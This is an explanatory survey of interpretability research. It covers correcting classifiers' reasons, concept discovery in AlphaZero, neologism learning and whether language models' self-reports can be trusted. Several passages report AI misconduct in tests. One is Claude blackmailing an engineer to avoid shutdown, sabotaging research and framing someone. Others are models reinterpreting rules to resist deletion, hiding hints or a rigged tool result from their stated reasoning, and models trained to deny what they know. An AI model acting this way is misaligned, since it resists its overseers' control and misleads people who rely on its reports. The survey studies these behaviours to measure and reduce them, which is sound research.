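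Another difficulty, raised by Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, is that what a user comes to believe about a model depends on the questions they happened to ask, which makes results hard to reproduce or compare. Kim and colleagues recognise this problem and describe the human as "entangled" in the method. If a user learns nothing, the model may have explained badly or the user may have asked unhelpful questions.

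Although every conversation is different, researchers can still compare what people know at the end. Kim and colleagues suggest letting a user discuss a model's criteria for a good answer with it, then showing the user new answers and asking which ones the model would rate highly. Researchers can check these predictions against the model's ratings. They can compare methods by assigning people to them at random and giving everyone the same test, as the chatbot experiments by He and Xuan and their colleagues did. Such a test shows whether a method helped on average, but not which part of the conversation helped.

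When the goal is to improve a model, researchers could instead measure whether the conversation helped a developer make it behave as intended. However, the developer might have achieved the same improvement by trial and error, without understanding the model any better.

Tests with people are also slow and expensive, so Kim and colleagues propose using language models as stand-ins for users during development. This works only if the models have trouble with the same things that confuse people. There is some reason to doubt this, because some of the language models Besch and Gerstenberg tested were poor at predicting which foil people would have in mind.

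Finally, a conversation does not automatically leave anything that other people can examine, whereas inspective methods produce a chart, a list or a diagram that a whole team can discuss. Kim and colleagues reply that the model can write a summary at the end, like the minutes of a meeting, and that people can help correct it. But if the model described itself wrongly in the conversation, the summary would probably repeat the mistake. The summary would be more useful if it also listed the user's predictions about the model and which of them were right.

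## How do people explain things to machines?

When Nadia challenged the bank's figures, its system corrected her record but kept using the same rule to approve loans. People also explain things to machines in order to change the rule itself. Ordinary training gives them little chance to do this, because a trainer labels a picture "horse" or rewards a robot for a good move without saying what made the label or move right.

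### Several rules fit the same labels

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) gives a small example of a rule that labels alone cannot convey. It uses two classes of five-by-five-pixel images. In the first class, the four corner pixels are always the same colour, and the middle three pixels of the top row are always three different colours. In the second class, neither is ever true. A network can classify every image correctly by checking only the corners or only the top row, so no number of labelled images can show which rule the trainer has in mind.

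In one experiment, a neural network could classify images using either a corner rule or a top-row rule. Trained on labels alone, it learned the corner rule every time. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 images, 5% of the total, it learned the top-row rule instead. Giving reasons also reduced the number of images the network needed to reach 95% accuracy, from almost 10,000 with labels alone to fewer than 100 when the researchers marked everything except the corners as irrelevant.

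The same thing happens by accident in real data. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined a classifier that scored well on a standard collection of photographs. They computed which pixels contributed most to its decisions, and for some horse pictures these were in the lower left corner, over a line of text giving the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this kind of tag. Cutting the tag out made the classifier much less likely to answer "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

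One image classifier recognised horses by a text tag in the pictures. Its test score had not revealed this, because the test pictures came from the same collection. Researchers call this kind of error Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. A person who could tell the classifier "it's a horse because of the animal, not the text" would rule out the tag without needing any new pictures.

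### Correcting the model's reasons

*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) proposed a way to do this, called explanatory interactive learning. The model picks an unlabelled picture that it could learn from, predicts the label, and highlights the parts that most influenced the prediction. If the label is wrong, the person corrects it. If the label and the highlights are both right, the person does nothing. The new case is a right label with a wrong reason, such as "horse" with the tag highlighted. The person then marks the highlighted parts that shouldn't matter, the model retrains with this correction, and the cycle repeats.

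When people explain things to a classifier, their input has to change the classifier itself, whereas in the film review experiment by Lai and colleagues it changed only which of the classifier's reasons the screen showed.

One way to apply the correction is to turn it into extra training examples. The program copies the horse picture several times, replaces the tag with random pixels, and labels every copy "horse". The model can't classify these copies correctly by relying on the tag. It could still treat the tag as a sure sign of a horse when the tag is present, so adding the tag to pictures of cats and buses may also help.

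The other way is the penalty that Ross and colleagues had introduced. Besides the error on the labels, they make training reduce a second quantity:

λ × Σₙ Σ_d [A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd (Σₖ log ŷ_nk)]²

Here n runs over the training examples, d over the features of each example (such as its pixels) and k over the classes. A_nd is 1 if a person has marked feature d of example n as irrelevant, and 0 if not. The network gives class k the probability ŷ_nk. The derivative measures the network's sensitivity to a feature, meaning how much the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities would change if the feature changed slightly. Suppose a loan network has a sensitivity of 2 to income and 3 to postcode, and a person has marked only the postcode as irrelevant. Before multiplying by λ, income adds nothing to the penalty and the postcode adds 3² = 9. If training reduces the sensitivity to the postcode to 1,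 the postcode adds only 1.

The number λ sets how much the penalty counts. Developers usually choose such settings by checking accuracy on data held back from training, but those data tend to contain the same misleading feature, so a network that uses that feature would score higher. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ until the penalty is about as large as the error on the labels. If λ is much higher than that, the network ignores the labels and does no better than guessing.

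Teso and Kersting compared the two methods on pictures of clothes with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the label in training but was random in the test. Accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one extra example per picture, and about 85% with three. The penalty did as well as three extra examples. The researchers simulated the corrections instead of collecting them from people, and assumed that they were always right and complete.

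Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) applied the penalty to the horse pictures in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*. Afterwards, the network's highlights no longer covered the tag, and its accuracy on five kinds of picture fell from 78% to 73%. Some of the loss may be from pictures that the network had classified correctly only because of the tag.

They also worked with plant scientists on a disease of sugar beet. Discs cut from healthy and infected leaves lay on a nutrient gel, and a camera recorded them at many wavelengths, including some the eye can't see. A network distinguished healthy from infected leaves with 99% accuracy, but it recognised the infected ones mainly by the gel, which also differed between the two groups. A plant scientist decided that the background was never a valid reason for classifying a leaf. After the researchers retrained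 the network with the penalty, it relied on the spots on the leaves, and its accuracy was 95%.

To test whether the network had really changed, the researchers replaced the background in the test pictures with average values, calculated in two ways. The original network's accuracy fell to 81% with one and 50% with the other, while the retrained network scored 87% and 82%. But none of the settings they tried made the network completely ignore the background in ordinary colour photographs.

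### Does the model use the approved reason?

The penalty acts on the network's explanation, in the hope that its decisions will change too. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether they do in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. They placed pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that went with the type of clothing, or a tint over the whole picture. Each shortcut matched the label in up to 95% of the training pictures, but only by chance in the test. Using outlines of the clothes, they trained some networks with a penalty that pushed their highlights towards the clothes, and others on extra pictures with everything except the clothes masked.

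The penalties increased the share of highlighting that fell on the clothes by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they raised test accuracy by at most 1.6 points. The extra pictures raised it by up to 4.8 points. They also made networks rely more on the clothes, which the researchers checked by showing the networks only the clothes or only the shortcut. The extra pictures worked less well against the tint, because it covers the clothes too.

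In one case, a combination of the methods raised accuracy, made the network rely less on the coloured square and moved its highlights to the clothes, but the highlights became less faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues think the training had changed the explanation more than the network's behaviour. The original network's highlights had looked wrong because they covered the square, but they were faithful because the network was using it.

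These gains are much smaller than those in the earlier experiments. The square in those experiments always revealed the label, while Dembinsky and colleagues' averages include weak shortcuts that left little to correct. Even so, better highlights are poor evidence that a correction has worked. They may also lead people to trust the network more than they should. In a study with 106 participants, Schramowski and colleagues found that people distrusted a classifier that highlighted the wrong pixels, even when its answers were right. People would not have this reason to distrust a network that had learned to highlight the right pixels but nothing else.

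In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) had already identified one reason the penalty can fail. It measures sensitivity only at the exact training example, and a network can be insensitive to a feature there but very sensitive to it after a tiny change. Their version penalises the greatest change in sensitivity that it can find, or prove possible, as the irrelevant features vary within a set range. They measured each classifier's accuracy on the group of test examples it handled worst. The table shows the best of their three variants for each task.

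| Task | No penalty | Ross penalty | Ghitu penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits with a grey square | 22% | 85% | 95% |
| Skin lesions, some with coloured patches nearby | 52% | 63% | 78% |
| Film reviews with a giveaway word | 0.1% | 65% | 83% |

For the film reviews, the researchers had put "spielberg" at the start of every positive review in the training data and "jonah" at the start of every negative one. Results on this task varied a lot from run to run. Still, the researchers measured what the classifiers did rather than how their explanations looked, so a penalty on explanations can change behaviour. Dembinsky and colleagues did not include this version in their comparison.

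### When the human's reasons are wrong or incomplete

Even experts don't always know the right reasons. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could be certain what a valid explanation would highlight for the infected beet leaves that had no visible symptoms. For such cases, Ross and colleagues suggest training a network, marking whatever it relied on most as irrelevant, and training another. After a few rounds, an expert can choose among several accurate networks that work in different ways.

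People also make mistakes when they mark features. Ghitu and colleagues deliberately added errors to their markings to see which ones mattered. Marking too small an area had little effect, but marking too large an area did the most damage because it taught the network to ignore features it needed. Since correct markings on a fifth of the examples were enough, they advise marking fewer examples more accurately. They also warn that when data contain several shortcuts, removing one can make a network rely more on the others.

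A correction can be accurate but leave out something important. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) used outlines of people to stop a network from guessing gender from the background. The outlines included clothing, so the network could still rely on stereotypes about clothes. The setting that moved the highlights furthest towards the person also reduced accuracy from 75% to 66%, and men's share of the misclassified pictures barely changed, from 46% to 48%. An outline lets a person show a network where to look but not what to look for, which is one reason to try teaching it a new word for a human concept instead.

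*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (2025) describes an algorithm by Dasgupta and Sabato that can learn even when the teacher sometimes breaks the rules of the exchange. The guaranteed limit on its mistakes depends on how often the teacher breaks them.

Machines can also help people give better corrections. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot names a feature that its reward leaves unclear, such as a nearby person or a laptop, before someone demonstrates the right movement. Otherwise the person would have to work out from the robot's behaviour what it had failed to learn.

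### Teaching language models the reasons

People can give a language model their reasons in words. The simplest way is to show it a few solved problems in a prompt and add a sentence to each about why the answer is right. Lampinen and colleagues tested this in 2022. But a prompt affects only the conversation it belongs to, so developers who want a lasting change have to put the reasons into the training data.

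Anthropic found that its model Claude 4 would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic first responded by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios, in which the assistant could have reached its goal by unethical means but did not. The rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime. The transcripts were consistent with a general rule against harming people to reach a goal, but also with much narrower rules about particular scenarios.

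The researchers then generated new transcripts with temporary instructions, such as to think carefully and act openly, and deleted the instructions before training. The assistant still behaved well in every transcript, but it discussed its ethical reasons more often. After training, misconduct fell to about 3%.

In a third set of transcripts, the assistant faced no temptations itself but gave thoughtful advice to users who described their own ethical dilemmas. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of the scenarios, and the resulting model also did better on a broader set of tests. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and why. The misconduct rate was about 1% with this step and 19% without it.

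Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than demonstrations alone, and that doing both seems to work best. Their comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reasons, because the transcripts with reasons are demonstrations too. The rewriting may also have improved the answers in ways unrelated to their reasons. They came closer to teaching principles alone by training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems, and then giving it ordinary chat training. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. All these figures describe what the models did, so the models had not merely learned to recite approved reasons. But the tests cover only a few scenarios, and the researchers say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in others.

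Another Anthropic study separated the two kinds of training. The researchers taught two openly available Qwen models a specification, a document describing how a model should behave, then trained them on conversations that followed it. For comparison, they trained the same models only on conversations in which the assistant reasoned before answering. The table shows the rates of misconduct.

| Model | Before | Conversations with reasoning | Specification, then conversations |
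|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither of the two steps came close to these results without the other.

According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the training documents had to present a behaviour as a consequence of a value, because mentioning the two together was not enough. Specifications that explained the values behind their rules also worked better in new situations than lists of rules. Models that had learned only the rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harm. For example, a model could describe its own deletion as an irreversible action that a rule was supposed to prevent.

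## What if a machine's concepts have no human word?

A contrastive explanation names a difference between the fact and the foil, so it only helps people who have a concept of the feature that differs. "A bee has a stinger and a fly doesn't" won't help someone who has never heard of stingers.

Suppose a bank's network approves the neighbour and refuses the applicant because of a pattern in how they move money between accounts that nobody has noticed or named. If the bank calls it "irregular spending" because that is the closest familiar phrase, the explanation will sound plausible but won't be faithful.

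Some machine concepts match human ones, so the explainer only has to find the right word. Others resemble a human concept but have different boundaries, so the human word fits most cases and misleads in the rest. Still others may have no human counterpart. Chess is a good place to look for all three kinds, because people have spent centuries naming its concepts and programs now play it far better than any human.

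### Human concepts in a chess program

AlphaZero, a program built by DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its neural network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a separate search explores how the game might continue. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, chose it as a hard test of whether human concepts can be found in a neural network. Researchers had already found such concepts in networks that process pictures or language, but those networks had learned from data that people produced.

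The researchers expressed each chess concept as a small program that takes a position and returns a number. For example, one returns 1 if a player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Other concepts came from Stockfish, a conventional chess program whose developers wrote formulas for ideas such as king safety. They then tried to predict these numbers from the activations at each layer of AlphaZero's network, using a linear probe. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Training changes the probe's weights but not the network.

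Probes detected many concepts poorly from the raw board or an untrained network, but well from the trained network. AlphaZero also learned to weigh the pieces much as people do. When the researchers predicted its evaluations from piece counts alone, the best-fitting weights for the pieces were close to the values beginners learn.

A human word can therefore accurately describe a concept even in a self-taught system. But a probe shows only that the activations contain some information, not that the network uses it. For instance, probes could find Stockfish's measure of "imbalance" in AlphaZero's early layers but not in the last shared layer, and the measure contributed almost nothing to predictions of AlphaZero's judgments. The probes' predictions were also usually incomplete, and most of the patterns the researchers found in later layers with another technique remain unexplained.

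### Familiar words with different boundaries

The journal version, by McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), contains signs that some of AlphaZero's concepts only partly match human ones. As AlphaZero improved, its activations first matched Stockfish's formula for threats more closely, then less closely. The same happened in later layers with Stockfish's measure of material, the total value of each side's pieces.

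The researchers also examined the positions where their probe's predictions of Stockfish's overall score were furthest off. In 12 of these, the probe gave White a higher score than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen during an exchange of pieces. The researchers suggest that AlphaZero's network looks slightly ahead, whereas Stockfish does this in other parts of its code. If so, a position's score means something slightly different in each program.

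Stockfish's formulas only approximate what players mean by these words. AlphaZero may have moved away from the formula for threats and closer to the human concept, or away from both.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for a concept with extremely odd boundaries. It applies to green things observed before a certain date and to blue things not observed before then. A network's concept of a risky borrower could be just as odd. In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund notes that some concepts like this may be too strange for people to learn in practice.

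### Teaching grandmasters without words

A probe can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. To find concepts that people lack, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025) compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines from the same search. They looked for the difference between the chosen line (the fact) and the worse lines (the foils) as a direction in AlphaZero's activations instead of a word.

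They searched for a list of weights, v, that gives the chosen line a higher score at every step:

v · (activations in the chosen line) > v · (activations in the rejected line)

Among the lists that do this, they took the one whose weights have the smallest total size, ignoring minus signs. This leaves most weights at zero. Suppose a layer's three activations are 2, 5 and 1 in the chosen line and 2, 3 and 4 in the rejected one. The weights (0, 1, 0) give scores of 5 and 3, so the second activation might carry the concept. But (0, 0, −1) also works, with scores of −1 and −4. Comparing more steps and more rejected lines rules out weights that fit by accident. If the plan is to prevent something, the chosen line should have the lower score.

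The researchers looked for advanced concepts in positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They focused on two layers where AlphaZero's games produced more varied activations than human games. In one of these layers, the activations from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the same number of positions from human games.

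Many of the candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first checked whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept. This version chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. This first filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

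The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each remaining list of weights from directions typical of AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number of directions typical of human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 1.8% of candidates passed both filters. Because the second filter is based only on games that people have played, it can't exclude ideas that players know but rarely use.

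The surviving concepts were hard to put into words. Schut and colleagues summarised one as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, a description that would fit countless ordinary games. They point out that any description will resemble existing concepts, because words belong to existing ideas, and that a truly new concept may need a new term. They used puzzles instead of verbal descriptions.

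In one puzzle, the grandmaster made the natural move and put a bishop on a good central square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further along the diagonal, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats it to that same central square. The pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a bad trade by the usual rules, and still come out ahead.

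The longer preprint, by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), names the four grandmasters who took part as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four have won world championship titles. Each tried puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. They never saw a label for any concept. The results are anonymous. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

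| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

(Schut and colleagues give the last gain as 6 points, which would fit 7 out of 16.) Together, the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but results this mixed imply at least 0.3, so the average is less certain than they suggest.

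The study also had no comparison group. The AI students learned less from random positions, but no grandmaster trained on those, so the grandmasters may have learned only that surprising moves are often right. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who already look for surprising moves. However, the scores may understate what the grandmasters learned, because in the final phase they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one.

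The method can find only concepts that correspond to a weighted sum of a few activations, and it assumes that a single concept explains each plan. The first filter also discards concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero cannot learn quickly, so it may be especially likely to discard the strangest ones. The study suggests that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but the researchers tested only those they had selected for being teachable.

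A bank could explain the unnamed pattern the same way, by showing the applicant pairs of applications in which the pattern changed the outcome. But few applicants would study examples as patiently as a grandmaster. The grandmasters also could not ask about their own foils. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their preferred move against AlphaZero to see why that move fails.

### Adding a word to a language model

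People who have learned a concept still need a convenient way to refer to it. Chess players can discuss each other's games because they share words such as "fork" and "pin". In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and machines need to develop neologisms, or new words, for each other's concepts. A successful word is general enough to be reused, unlike a word for one exact arrangement of chairs around a table, but precise enough to be informative, unlike "thing".

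Hewitt and colleagues also think new words would discourage people from seeing human concepts where there are none. In 2017, OpenAI found an activation, later called the sentiment neuron, that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. They would call its concept "sentiment_M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

A language model first turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They add a new word with its own embedding and put it in a set of requests, each paired with one response that has the desired quality and one that lacks it. Training adjusts only the new embedding, to make the model favour the first response over the second. The word comes to mean whatever separates the two responses. If a user leaves the word out, the model behaves exactly as before.

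In two examples, the researchers used neologisms to teach human concepts to Gemma, a language model from Google. When they asked for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words, Gemma's answers were always too short. Many more answers had the right length when the researchers replaced "ensure" in these requests with a neologism. The other neologism meant "diverse". When the researchers asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number, compared with 69% for ten random guesses. Gemma's guesses varied much more when the request included the neologism.

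Their last example goes from machine to human. Gemma wrote several responses to each request and scored them, and the researchers trained a word, "good_M", on its highest and lowest scorers. Gemma wrote an effusive recipe when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good_M, but when asked for one that was extremely *not* good_M, it declined to provide a recipe that might be unsafe. Gemma had often scored refusals lowest, so the word helped reveal something about how Gemma scores responses. On average, Gemma gave 3.8 out of 5 to responses meant to be extremely good_M and 3.2 to those meant to be the opposite.

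A person who sees the word "good_M" still has to work out its meaning from examples, as the grandmasters did. Hewitt and colleagues accept that having a name for a concept is not the same as understanding it.

### Asking a model what its new word means

Another option is to ask the model for a definition. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught Gemma words for seven qualities, such as flattery, and asked it to describe them. They call this self-verbalisation. To test a description, they replaced the word with it in the request and checked whether Gemma responded the same way. Another model wrote the long descriptions by summarising Gemma's answers to 12 questions about each word. In the table, 0% is Gemma's normal behaviour and 100% matches the examples that defined the word.

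| Quality | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Overuses "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refuses to answer | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions usually worked well, although Gemma had never been given a definition of any of the words. The synonyms were less reliable. Some seem to reflect the embedding's starting point instead of what it learned. The word for overusing "like" started with the embedding of "single". Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", and they had almost no effect.

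In an informal experiment, the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the word that produced one-sentence answers. Its reply wrongly described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and included "lack" among the synonyms. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and its tiramisu recipe was little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The same request cut the median answer of another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 sentences to four, although the researchers had trained the new word only in Gemma.

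Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it makes both models answer briefly, although to people it seems unrelated to brevity. They didn't test how people would respond to a request for "a lack answer", and some might well give a short one. Still, the result shows that an ordinary English word can affect a model in ways its dictionary meaning doesn't suggest.

In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) found that neologisms changed a model's behaviour more effectively than a common form of fine-tuning with the same data and settings. But when they asked the model about a neologism, it sometimes answered with other new words, which the user would then have to decipher.

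In experiments by Hewitt and colleagues, people could use the new words but the models could not. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also trains the numbers that a model needs to produce the word. It teaches the word through questions about its meaning as well as requests, to give the model a richer understanding of the word.

### Are existing words enough?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that using long descriptions in ordinary language instead of new words would be too cumbersome, though they concede that such descriptions may be able to convey any concept. Without the word "house", people would have to describe one every time, and they could not combine it with other words to make "houseboat" or "courthouse". A new word is more useful the more often its concept comes up. An applicant who needs one explanation can read a paragraph, but a loan officer who sees the same pattern every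 day would want a word for it.

All seven qualities began as English instructions, such as "Be as concise as possible", so it is not surprising that the long descriptions in the table worked almost as well as the new words. That result therefore seems to give the sceptic only limited support. A harder case in the same study was a word for answers that a stronger model, Gemini, would rate as more probable than a reference answer. Gemma succeeded 67% of the time with the word and 28% with five examples in the prompt. The researchers did not report whether a description would have worked.

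Some concepts might be impossible to convey through either descriptions or new words. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, consider how people could communicate with users of "alien content". Eklund distinguishes several things they might mean by this. A concept like "grue" is strange, but English can define it in a sentence. A more alien language might consist only of parts of speech that human languages lack, with no names or predicates. It might express something like constraints on probabilities instead of having sentences that are true or false.

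Eklund believes such languages are possible, though with complications. If an AI system used one, neologism learning might not help, at least in its present form. In a request such as "Give me a ___ answer", the new word takes the place of an adjective, so it can only capture a concept that works like an adjective.

### Will the concepts converge?

Others expect the mismatch to shrink as AI systems improve. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) reports that different networks increasingly represent the same things in similar ways, even when one learned from pictures and another from text. It proposes that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If human minds have a similar model, human words should fit machine concepts better as the machines improve.

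AlphaZero provides some support for this, since it learned many human chess concepts on its own. McGrath and colleagues also found that these concepts developed in much the same way when they retrained it from scratch. However, its preferences did not always converge. In one famous opening, two of four training runs strongly favoured one reply and two strongly favoured another, although many experts think the replies are equally good.

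Researchers still disagree about what is converging, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out. Two networks might both place crows nearest to ravens and magpies, while one places birds as a group closer to bats and the other places them closer to aeroplanes. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that networks converge only on close neighbours. After calibration, agreement on neighbours still grows with model size, but the growth in a more global measure of similarity largely disappears. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also describes agreement on neighbours as robust.

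Even that measure needs care, because agreement about neighbours seems to collapse when researchers test more items. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes this at least partly to how researchers count neighbours. If they always compare the ten nearest, those ten lie closer together as more items are added, which makes the test stricter.

Even if two networks treat the same items as neighbours, human words may not fit their concepts. Both could place a pair of loan applicants side by side but draw the line between safe and risky borrowers in different places. People may also group things differently from the way networks do. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a more direct test using recordings of brain activity. If brains share the same model of reality, larger models should match the recordings better than smaller ones, and models that handle both pictures and text should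 match them better than models that handle only one.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap to widen again once machines outperform people, because a machine with abilities no person has probably also has concepts no person has. Both sides could be partly right, since a system could learn more and more human concepts while also developing its own. AlphaZero may have done so. It learned to value the pieces as people do, but its concepts matched Stockfish's measure of threats less closely as its play improved.

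## Can a language model's account of its own workings be trusted?

A language model that refuses a loan can also write a reason if the applicant asks for one. Like the text generator that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, it may write a plausible reason that isn't faithful to how it made the decision.

Hewitt and colleagues tested Gemma's descriptions of its new words by putting each description in place of the word. The counterfactual test similarly checks a model's stated reasons, by testing whether they let a person predict how the model would answer altered inputs. Suppose a bank's language model refuses Nadia a loan and gives her debts as the reason. A reader would predict that the model would approve her if her debts were much lower, and that a different postcode would change nothing. Anyone with access to the model can check both predictions by running it again. If it approves the same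 application with another postcode, the explanation left out a factor that affected the decision.

People can guess some of these answers without an explanation, because they know roughly how banks work. A fair test therefore compares readers who saw the explanation with readers who saw only the decision. A vague reason, such as "your overall circumstances", can't be proved wrong because it predicts nothing, but it doesn't help readers guess the answers either. Passing the test shows only that an explanation works for the inputs tested.

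A model can also write the altered input itself. This self-generated counterfactual has to change the output, and it should change the input no more than necessary. Suppose the model's decisions follow the earlier rule, under which Nadia's income of £30,000 qualifies her once her debts fall from £10,000 to £5,000. If its counterfactual gives her debts of £7,000, running the model on that input will show that it still rejects her. If the counterfactual gives her no debts at all, the model will approve her, but she will learn little about the limit.

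### Reasons that models leave out

Researchers can also add something to the input that changes the answer and check whether the model mentions it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues gave models questions with hints, such as a professor's opinion about the right answer. Denamganaï's *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites their finding that the models' written reasoning rarely mentioned the hints they had used.

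Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a similar omission. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, it always gave one. After they added a formula to its instructions that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The effect was fragile and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

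In another of their tests, a user asked the same model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. A user would have assumed that the tool had returned 491.

Models also report their own confidence poorly. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) cites a study in which Yuan and colleagues trained a simple linear model to predict from a language model's activations whether its answer was correct. The linear model could do this, but the language model's stated confidence gave almost no information about whether it was right. The activations therefore contained information about correctness that was missing from the stated confidence.

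Training might close some of this gap. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Li and colleagues, who trained models to explain parts of their own computation, for example by predicting what would happen if researchers replaced some of their activations. The models explained their own computations better than a different model could, so they seem to have some privileged access to how they work.

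But training can also teach a model to give a false account. For one set of tests, researchers trained models to tailor their answers to a user of a particular gender, and to deny knowing the user's gender when asked. Asking those models would not reveal what they were doing. The kind of conversation Kim and colleagues propose has the same weakness, because it relies on the model's cooperation. Researchers have therefore tried to get descriptions from the activations instead.

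### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues built theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. A user runs the original model on some text and records its activations at one layer. The oracle then receives a prompt with a placeholder for each activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?".

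After the oracle's second layer, the program adds each recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

new h = h + |h| × v ÷ |v|

The vertical bars mean the length of a list of numbers, treated as an arrow. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 10), dividing it by its length gives (0, 1), and multiplying that by the length of h gives (0, 5). The program adds this to h to get (3, 9). The scaling keeps an unusually large activation from overwhelming the oracle's own activation.

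The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. In some, it answers questions about a model's hidden instructions. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text or predicts the words just before or after the point the activation came from. Training took ten hours on one high-end chip for a small model with eight billion weights.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on questions unlike these. Each of 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The word was missing from the prompts too, so an oracle could not find it by reconstructing the text. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. On a task where a model followed a hidden instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. Simpler methods that don't use the activations can also work, such as making the model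 complete the sentence "The secret is...". The oracles matched or beat the best of these on two of three secret-keeping tasks.

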